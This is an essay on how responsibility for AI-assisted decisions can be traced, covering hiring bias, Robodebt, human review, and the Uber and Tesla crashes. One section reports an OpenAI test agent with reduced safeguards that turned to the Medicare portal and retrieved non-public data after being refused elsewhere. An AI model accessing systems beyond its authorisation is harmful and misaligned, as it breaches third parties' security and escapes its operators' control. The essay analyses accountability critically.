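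Suppose an agent of this kind tells a hospital that a patient would have refused a ventilator. Her son may agree but still want to know whether his mother made the decision years ago, his sister made it relying on the agent, or the doctor made it. Each would owe him a different explanation. Sim and Choo suggest that in such sensitive settings, keeping clear who decided may matter more than making the system more autonomous.

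### Public decisions and the Robodebt scheme

When a government makes the decision, traceable responsibility also matters to citizens in general, not just to the person affected. Public officials exercise power on behalf of voters, and that power is legitimate only if voters can hold someone to account for its use through the representatives they elect. If an official decision cannot be traced to anyone, voters have no one to hold to account, even if the decision is correct.

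Schmitz and Bryson develop this argument from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Officials accept rules, records and a chain of command. In return, they carry little or no personal blame for decisions that comply with the rules, because responsibility passes up the chain to people who answer to the public. The arrangement fails if responsibility passes to something that can't be held to account, which Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink". They argue that ethics sinks result from how people design systems and institutions, and that using AI doesn't make them inevitable.

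Their framework sets three requirements for AI in government:

- There must be clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI affects. These also have to cover vendors and consultants.
- The people using a system must be able to check that it works correctly.
- AI must not undermine either the faithful implementation of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

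The third requirement is partly about disagreement, because officials with different moral outlooks correct each other, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. Schmitz and Bryson worry that widespread use of the same AI systems would remove some of this variety of outlooks.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test for the framework because it caused a serious failure of accountability but used no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used annual tax data to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the second half. The tax data gave only her yearly total. The scheme divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. The government then told people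 like her to disprove the debt or pay it.

The causal trace was therefore simple, but tracing responsibility was much harder. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow officials to use averages in this way, yet the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 stated that no new legislation was necessary. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected debts based on averaging. The department continued to use the method on other people and did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Only a royal commission, which reported in 2023, established publicly who had known what.

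The framework's second requirement fits one failure very well. Anyone could have checked the averages against payslips, and officials had done such checks before. Under the scheme, the people accused had to do the checking themselves, and many no longer had the documents.

The first requirement fits Robodebt less well because Australia already had human lines of accountability, running from case officers through department heads to ministers. They failed largely because people did not pass bad news along them. Anyone applying a framework that requires clear lines should also check whether a legal warning or a lost appeal will reach someone with the power to stop the scheme. Robodebt was also not an ethics sink in Schmitz and Bryson's stricter sense of a gap hidden by treating the wrong thing as a moral agent, because nobody thought the scheme's arithmetic was a moral agent.

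After the commission, a separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. So responsibility could eventually be traced, about five years after the scheme stopped.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent belonged to OpenAI's internal testing and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, the main dates were:

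- **19 June.** The agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It turned to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
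- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September.** Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September.** Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. OpenAI had known for about four weeks before it told the agency, and by then nearly twelve weeks had passed since the break-in.

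OpenAI could work out from its records what the agent had done, but nobody looked at the relevant ones for almost two months. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. If a causal trace stays unread in an archive, nobody can use it to get redress or learn from what happened.

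On 6 October, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the company chose the inbox it did because people there saw the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

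Kwon gave a full answer of the kind that the argument for traceability requires, and no AI system could have given it on OpenAI's behalf. He explained the company's reasons, accepted that they were not good enough, and said that OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information. He also said that OpenAI had reported another break-in to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, which was some sign that its practice was already changing.

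Kwon also agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could currently choose whether to tell anyone about a breach.

But an executive's testimony can't settle everything. Kwon's explanation referred to what "people were thinking" but didn't identify who decided to wait or who let an agent with reduced safeguards reach the open internet. OpenAI's own review found that the agent had seen no patient records, and politicians could not verify this by asking him. Nor could the committee decide whether anyone had committed a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the hack as breaking no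 current law, but it reports a narrower statement from the federal police, who had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Later disclosures revealed more about the Australian side than about OpenAI's. The tabled emails show how slowly the news moved through the government. A rapid review, completed by November, was also about the government. The full title of its *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, refers to "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings.

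The government accepted all the recommendations and announced that it would make reporting mandatory, although the recommendation was only to "consider" doing so. It also plans to consider an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no deadlines or sanctions and did not define when a model counts as out of control.

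### Compensation without a culprit

Much redress is possible without tracing responsibility to anyone. New Zealand has had a public accident compensation scheme since 1974. People injured in accidents can get treatment and part of their lost earnings without proving fault, and in return they generally can't sue for compensatory damages. A similar fund could pay job applicants whom an AI system treated unfairly.

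This defeats the argument from redress as far as money is concerned. The fund would still need some causal trace to check that the agent's ranking had disadvantaged April, but it could pay her without anyone establishing who chose the agent. Robodebt supports this conclusion, because the government began refunding people in 2020, three years before the royal commission reported.

But money was only part of April's claim. A fund can't reconsider her application, so she still has to find someone at the company who can.

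The other reasons for traceability still apply. A payment would not give April an explanation. A government that compensated citizens from a fund without saying who made the decisions would be generous but not accountable. The fund might encourage prevention if it charged careless companies higher premiums, but it would then need to trace claims at least as far as the company.

### Reporting without blame

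Aviation regulators have long recognized that people who expect blame have a reason to keep quiet. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

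This practice counts strongly against the argument from incentives, since the threat of blame may make people more careful but also makes them hide what went wrong. It supports the argument from learning, because NASA's analysts can telephone a pilot to ask about details before they remove the name, which they could not do if nobody knew who had been flying. Learning therefore seems to need answerability more than punishment.

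In the Medicare case, OpenAI might have been tempted not to send the email if it had faced a large fine for the break-in. HeadTopics reports that, under Australia's plans, companies that make timely reports can expect some protection from penalties.

The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot who ignores a hazard may die in a crash, whereas OpenAI had much less to lose from a flaw in somebody else's website. That is a reason to give generous protection to individual engineers who speak up and less to their employers. Confidential reports also don't satisfy the claim to reasons or improve public legitimacy, because the people affected never find out who decided what.

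### Responsibility of the whole system

Some writers think it is a mistake to look for particular people to hold responsible. Di Stasio and colleagues describe a proposal by Susanne Beck to treat a robot as a legal person that combines the responsibilities of its users, sellers, producers and others. A victim could then make a claim against that legal person without having to separate those responsibilities.

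Bundling could make redress easier, as a compensation fund would, but it helps less with the rest. Di Stasio and colleagues object that it combines things that need separate assessment, such as the designers' choices, the limits set by the finance team and customers' misuse of a product. A bundle also can't attend a hearing, give reasons and promise to act differently.

The proposal is more convincing as a warning against insisting that an individual be held responsible. In the Medicare case, it may well be that no single person caused the four-week delay and that OpenAI had no procedure for telling a foreign government. The company can answer for that. The four reasons for tracing responsibility still hold, because a trace may end at an organisation. The objection defeats only the assumption that it must always end with a single person.

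### A name is not enough

A company that has to name someone as responsible can choose whoever it can most easily spare. Schmitz and Bryson guard against this by requiring that accountable people have real discretion as well as a reason to fear punishment. Someone who fears punishment but lacks discretion only absorbs blame for a system they can't control.

If the person named as responsible is a scapegoat, only the argument from redress is likely to hold, because the company can still pay compensation. The arguments from prevention, the claim to reasons and legitimacy do not support tracing responsibility to that person, who did not make the choice. They are still good reasons to look for the person who did.

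If Herbert's company put his name at the bottom of every rejection letter the hiring agent sends, April would know whom to write to. But if Herbert can't stop the agent and has no say over its permissions, he can't tell her why it had access to her address or keep it from using the next applicant's.

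## When a person's approval is a decision

Herbert's signature on a rejection letter shows that he approved it, but people also approve website terms without reading them. In the version of his case with a decision support system, he followed the system's recommendation to exclude April. Whether he decided to reject her or only relayed the recommendation depends on what he could know and do at the time.

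### Why Herbert may not be to blame

Baum and colleagues, who devised that version, think April should be able to blame someone. If she can't, she is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though people built and used the system that harmed her. They also expect Herbert to take more care if he could be blamed.

The people behind an AI system are often hard to hold responsible for a particular output. They may have tested the system thoroughly, and even made it as unbiased as anyone could, and still been unable to foresee that output. Baum and colleagues therefore often want a person to see each recommendation and make the final choice.

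But giving Herbert the final choice doesn't make him responsible for the discrimination. Baum and colleagues separate direct responsibility for an act from indirect responsibility, which comes from an earlier fault such as careless ignorance. Herbert isn't directly responsible, because he didn't have the system's reasons and so was not in a position to know that he was discriminating. He isn't indirectly responsible either, because he had good grounds for trusting the system.

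Baum and colleagues think Herbert is even worse off if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has read the ten best applications and put April in his top three because of her experience, her grades from Yale and her knowledge of a foreign language. The system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that a system without explanations is pointless when it agrees with him and undermines his responsibility when it disagrees.

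Both halves of this dilemma seem too strong. Agreement can be useful, as when a second opinion makes a doctor more confident in a diagnosis. And Herbert could sensibly settle a disagreement without seeing any reasons if he knew whose past choices had turned out better. Most of us rely on weather forecasts this way. Herbert's excuse still holds, though, because a good record would not protect April. A system can pick excellent employees overall and still reject Black women unfairly.

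### Explanations that give reasons

Baum and colleagues want the system to show Herbert which considerations counted for and against April, and how heavily. He could then find out how his assessment differs from the system's. The two may be based on different facts, for example if the system has recorded less work experience than April has, or on the same facts treated differently.

In one example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as a sign that April lacks integrity. An unscrupulous Herbert agrees that the degree has no value, but he likes the bribe because it suggests that April's family is rich and well connected. Once he can see the system's reasons, he can accept or reject them, and others can blame him for his choice. If the system had reported only that it would have recommended April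 without the bribe, he would not know whether it counted the bribe against her or just ignored the degree.

Reasons can also expose indirect discrimination. Suppose the system marked April down for her university, her hobbies and her postcode. Herbert might recognise that the university is historically Black and check how the system rated similar candidates.

This works only if the explanation is accurate. Engineers often have to explain a complex model with a simpler one that behaves similarly in cases like April's, so the reasons on Herbert's screen may be approximations. If those reasons left out the postcode and included only three harmless considerations, he would have an even better excuse than before.

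Herbert could also discover the bias without an explanation, for instance by resubmitting April's application under a different name. Kozlovski quotes the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio as saying that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. That seems right, although an explanation may often be the easiest way for someone in Herbert's position to learn what he is doing.

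### Whose decision it is

Herbert's approval might fail to be his own decision even if the system treated everyone fairly. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, imagines a recruiter called Susan, who values diversity, team spirit and specialist skills, and is wary of workaholics. If she reads the applications herself, her choice expresses these values. But she is short of time, so she uses a tool that ranks the candidates. She doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it assesses a candidate's commitment to diversity. If she follows its ranking, her choice depends on value judgements she has never endorsed.

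Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, because the decision does not express the values of the person who officially made it. Even if the tool's values happened to match Susan's, the gap would remain, because she also needs some insight into those values. Zeiser suggests three remedies. The tool could show Susan its values so that she can endorse them, she could adjust them to match her own, or the tool could supply information without recommending anyone.

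The last remedy is only partial, because value judgements also affect how a tool describes things. For example, someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable when a medical tool labels moles as potentially cancerous. A doctor who relies on the label adopts that judgement, perhaps without knowing it. Zeiser therefore thinks decisions can be more or less a person's own.

Employees often make decisions by applying other people's values. A judge who dislikes a sentencing law, for example, still makes a decision when she applies it. But she knows what the law requires and can explain how she applied it, and Susan can't do the same with the ranking. So it seems more important for Susan to understand the standard she is applying than to agree with it.

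A prejudiced Herbert is a harder case for Zeiser. Suppose he doesn't want to hire Black women but doesn't know that the tool is also biased against them. Zeiser's requirement of insight implies that the rejection doesn't express Herbert's agency. Yet Zeiser also draws on the idea that biased behaviour is attributable to people who would endorse the bias if they knew about it, and this Herbert would. We can think badly of his attitude, but it didn't affect what happened to April if he would have followed the tool even without it.

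### Three changes to the case

Small changes to the original case show where the two arguments differ.

| Change | Is Herbert to blame? | Is the decision his own? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| He knew of complaints that the system was biased | Yes, for relying on it without asking questions | The reliance is, but the system's standard isn't |
| He could see that the system had marked April down for her ethnicity | Yes | Yes, if he accepted that reason |
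| The reasons were one click away, but he had no time to read them | Usually not | No |

If Herbert knew of the complaints, ignorance no longer excuses him. But he still doesn't know what the system prioritized, so on Zeiser's account the rejection isn't fully his own. A person can therefore be to blame for approving a decision that doesn't express their values.

If he could see the system's reasons, the two arguments agree. He knew that he was discriminating, and he went along with it.

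Making the reasons available isn't enough if Herbert has no time to read them. If reading the reasons for every applicant would take longer than his working day, he was not "in a position to know" them in any useful sense, even though a company could say he was because he only had to click. The blame would then fall mainly on whoever set his workload, unless Herbert could easily have asked for more time or was rushing to get home early.

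### What a real decision requires

These cases suggest five conditions that have to be met before a company can treat Herbert's approval as a real decision:

- Information: he knows what the system recommends, on what grounds, and how it tends to fail.
- Competence: he can judge that information. A suspicious postcode will mean nothing to him if he doesn't know the city.
- Time: he can examine the case before he has to answer.
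- Authority to refuse: he can reject the recommendation without needing permission that never comes or suffering for it at his next appraisal.
- A live alternative: something else can happen if he refuses. If nobody has time to read the applications that the system left out, the post will stay empty until he accepts its shortlist.

It is easy to confuse the authority to reject a system's recommendation with having a workable alternative. A nurse may have full authority to reject an automated treatment plan, but rejecting it will help the patient little if no doctor is available to make another one.

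All five conditions come in degrees, and meeting them makes a real decision possible but doesn't guarantee one. If Herbert meets all five and signs without looking, he can't use his own carelessness to show that he decided nothing, because he had a fair chance to decide. But if the company takes away one of the conditions, it takes on some of the responsibility for what he approves.

The company should also decide what happens when Herbert runs out of time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants each checked whether 12 cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. They worked with or without recommendations from an AI assistant and had ten minutes per case, after which the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. That is harmless in a simulation,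 but in a real court the same setting would count a reviewer's lack of time against the defendant.

### How people respond to biased advice

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Kyra Wilson as saying that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. Whether this protects applicants depends on how reviewers respond to biased advice.

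Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, who screened applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore had to favour one group by choosing two men from it and one from the other.

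Participants first chose without advice. They then did three more rounds with recommendations that the researchers had written in advance to simulate an AI system. One set was unbiased, one was severely biased, and one was moderately biased, at rates based on the behaviour of three real language models. For high-status jobs, the results were as follows:

| Type of advice | Recommendations favouring white men | Estimated chance that a participant favoured white men |
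|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other men | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other men | 0% | 9% |

The participants corrected almost none of the moderate bias and only a little of the severe bias. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and the advice often influenced even participants who called it poor.

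This doesn't show that people will reject a better candidate on a computer's recommendation. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so it was reasonable to use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. Each participant also saw only a few sets of recommendations, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. But many real hiring decisions are also close, and a bias that affects only close decisions can still exclude a lot of people. Herbert could do his job as well as these participants did and still pass on nearly all of the system's bias.

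The evidence on training reviewers is weaker than the University of Washington's account suggests. The university reports that bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. Wilson and colleagues describe this as a trend. Task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing *fewer* Asian men for low-status jobs.

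Giving reviewers better information may help more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), whose title states its main finding, reports a parole experiment in which cases varied in features such as the prisoner's ethnicity and the level of bias. The researchers measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendation. This measure should be interpreted carefully, because agreeing with a good recommendation is not a mistake. The finding supports Baum and colleagues' hope that explanations can improve decisions, although participants in an experiment are under less pressure than Herbert would be at work.

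Human review has also helped outside the laboratory. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls to a child protection hotline need investigation. Software gave the staff a risk score for each call, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

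These workers could notice when a score didn't fit because they had the caller's account and other information about the family. The participants in the résumé experiment had only four minutes with the documents, and nothing in them could show that a recommendation was wrong, since the candidates were equally good.

The timing of a review may also matter. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for social science with AI in which researchers must approve the work at set points, before they can see the results that depend on it. The paper reports that such a workflow can materially reduce failures. It did not measure how long the researchers spent on each approval or what they looked at, and the workflow left routine tasks to ordinary code, so it is hard to say how much the human review contributed. Herbert could still easily apply the idea by ranking the candidates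 himself before he sees the system's list.

### When recommendations outrun the reviewer

Even a competent reviewer with good information can check only so many cases a day. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) analyses what happens when a company exceeds that limit. The paper is about programmers who approve code written by AI agents, but its argument also applies to Herbert.

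Romanchuk and Bondar write G for the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H for the number that a reviewer can properly check in that time. As long as G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision. As G grows beyond H, the reviewer has less time for each one, until they can no longer work out what they are approving. Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

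Suppose Herbert has to approve 400 recommendations in a six-hour day, which leaves 54 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking 60 of them takes the whole day, and he has to sign the other 340 without checking them. To check them all, the company would need almost seven people. If 20 of the 400 recommendations are discriminatory and Herbert picks his 60 at random, he will on average check three of the 20 and approve the other 17 unread. The company's records will show 400 approvals without showing which 60 he checked.

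This can happen even if Herbert is not lazy or gullible. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish the vacuum from complacency, because a reviewer with too many cases has to rely on shortcuts, however conscientious they are.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks, a natural response, can make things worse. Suppose the company buys software that puts a green tick next to each recommendation if the applicant's documents are complete and the dates are consistent. The ticks are accurate, but they don't show whether the system ranked people by their commute. They are also much quicker to read than an application, so Herbert may start to approve anything with a tick. If he rarely opens applications, he will also get worse at judging them, which reduces H further.

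This description of what can go wrong is convincing, but some automated checks would help. If software picked out the 60 most suspicious recommendations, including 15 of the 20 discriminatory ones, Herbert could examine 15 discriminatory recommendations instead of about three in the same amount of time. The software would direct his checking, unlike the green ticks, which gave him a reason to skip it. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools can raise the limit, but they point out that the company can always exceed the new limit by increasing the volume again.

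Their paper offers no data, but software companies have begun to provide some. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers did not get any faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

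The reviewers still seem to examine the changes they approve, though. After the order, changes written with AI received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. This is some evidence against the idea that understanding collapses once the workload passes a threshold. People may instead review fewer changes but still review those carefully. Skipping a review is at least more honest than signing off without one, because nobody reading the records later will think a person checked the change.

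*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the growing review workload can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options. An organisation can let the system decide and accept liability for the results, which is close to StrongDM's rule. It can instead slow the system down until people can keep up, or make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions rather than single ones.

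Responsibility for batches would suit Herbert's company quite well. Nobody can tell from one close decision that a system favours white men, as the résumé experiment suggests, but a director who compared invitation rates across all 400 applicants might notice it at once. April would still need someone who could reopen her application, so the director would also have to handle individual complaints.

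Someone is still responsible here, though the word "vacuum" may suggest otherwise. Perhaps nobody understood the 340 recommendations that Herbert only signed. But whoever decided to give him 400 a day had the authority to set his workload and could have seen, with simple arithmetic, that he couldn't check them all.

### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame Herbert, because his name is on the letters. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

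One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose behaviour they misunderstood. The automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, so pilot error alone doesn't explain the crash.

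The idea of a moral crumple zone does not excuse every operator. It applies to Herbert for the 340 recommendations he couldn't check. But he had a fair chance to notice a problem in the 60 he examined, so blaming him for a careless mistake in those would not be scapegoating.

### Two car crashes

Both kinds of case are harder to recognise in court than in invented examples. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

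Vasquez therefore met several of the conditions for a real decision. She had the authority to brake, braking was a viable option, and she would have had some time to do it if she had been watching. This makes her partly to blame, and the term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits her.

But Uber had made her job harder by disabling the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving, and by cutting the crew from two people to one. People who watch a machine do most of the work for hours tend to stop paying attention, even if they are able to brake. The investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about this well-known problem.

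Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Kozlovski uses the crash to argue that a safety driver designated as the responsible person also needs the right physical and mental training, and a system that makes it feasible to act on that responsibility.

A jury in Miami divided responsibility differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) summarises the facts. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using its Autopilot driver assistance. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

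In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages.

The two outcomes are less contradictory than they look, because a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. The drivers' roles also differed, since Uber paid Vasquez to supervise an experimental car and McGee was a customer using a product. Still, the Miami verdict shows that a court can find a driver seriously at fault without clearing the company that built the system. The percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide the compensation, so Tesla's share doesn't imply that McGee deserves less blame.

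The appeal depends partly on what McGee could reasonably have believed about the car. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that Angulo and the Benavides estate told the appeals court in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety. If he was misled, Tesla contributed to his failure to watch the road by giving him poor information. Tesla blames his recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash.

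In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The case was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict. If the court only reduced the punitive damages, the jury's finding that Tesla and McGee were both at fault would stand.

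## Keeping the decision traceable in design and law

The Miami jury divided the responsibility six years after the crash. People who build, buy and regulate a system can try to decide much earlier who will be responsible for what it does. The best-known standard for this is "meaningful human control" over lethal force, which campaigners and governments called for in the debate about autonomous weapons. The principle was popular, but nobody had explained in detail what it required.

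In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give an account of such control that engineers could design for. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally, or may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions affect the outcome may misjudge what the system can do.

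Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing, which adapt Fischer and Ravizza's requirements that a decision process respond to reasons and be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to include machines, so the process that rejected April would include the software, Herbert and the company's rules.

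### Tracking

The tracking condition replaces Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of responding to reasons. Under it, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It was tracking the background rather than the animal, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

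The hiring agent makes the same kind of mistake when it ranks applicants by commute. An engineer could show this by changing only the address on April's application. If that moved her up 200 places, the agent was not tracking her suitability.

People can also meet the condition by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. The company could delete home addresses from the database instead of teaching the agent when to ignore them.

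Tracking does not guarantee that a system does good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot follow the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to *her* reasons.

### Tracing

The tracing condition replaces ownership. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects.

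The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Because nobody meets both parts, there is still a responsibility gap. The hiring case could easily have the same gap, with engineers who know about the bias and an HR executive who knows he will have to answer for the rejections.

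This is why a company cannot meet the condition just by naming someone. Appointing Herbert as the "responsible person" may make him expect blame, but it does not give him any knowledge of the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a procedure may require a general to assess a weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law and its vulnerability to hackers without ensuring that she can.

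Users and designers therefore have duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and its designers should make that check possible. Before he agrees to review recommendations, Herbert should likewise ask what he will see, and the provider should be able to tell him.

The condition doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski says this is deliberate, so that the condition can fit different settings. If it required expert knowledge of a model's inner workings, perhaps nobody could meet it for a large language model. A more useful standard would require enough knowledge of the system's failure modes to choose sensible precautions.

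### Which reasons should a system track?

Suppose Herbert turns down people with long commutes because he believes they soon leave. That belief is part of his motivating reason, the reason he acts on. But if these people stay as long as anyone else, he has no normative reason to turn them down, meaning nothing about their commute actually counts against them. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the tracking condition does not specify whether it refers to motivating or normative reasons.

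A tool that tracked Herbert's motives would copy his mistake. Yet Veluwenkamp finds that researchers who applied the condition mostly wrote about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. This focus does not fit the theory they rely on. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, but Fischer and Ravizza excuse her because she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. The reasons that matter for responsibility must therefore be normative.

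This creates another problem if the tracking condition is supposed to help identify who is responsible. Utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everyone. If the unfairness of discrimination gives the provider, the manager and Herbert the same reason to prevent it, we cannot identify which of them is responsible by learning that a system responds to that reason.

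Veluwenkamp considers three replies. Defenders could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then their engineering standard would conflict with a major moral theory. They could return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could use tracking only to describe how a system should behave, and use tracing to determine who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, which also better explains the commander's case. Her weapon does not respond to the reasons against an unlawful attack, so it fails the tracking condition if that condition concerns normative reasons. She is still responsible, because she knew what the weapon would do.

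Kozlovski replies that a system should not always follow normative reasons either. If a gambler asks his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund, it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. Other researchers suggest limiting in advance which reasons a system considers, though someone would then have to be accountable for where those limits are set. A car, for example, would consider road safety but not whether the trip is wise.

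### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's own objection is that good reasons often don't favour one option over the others. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they don't seem exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't.

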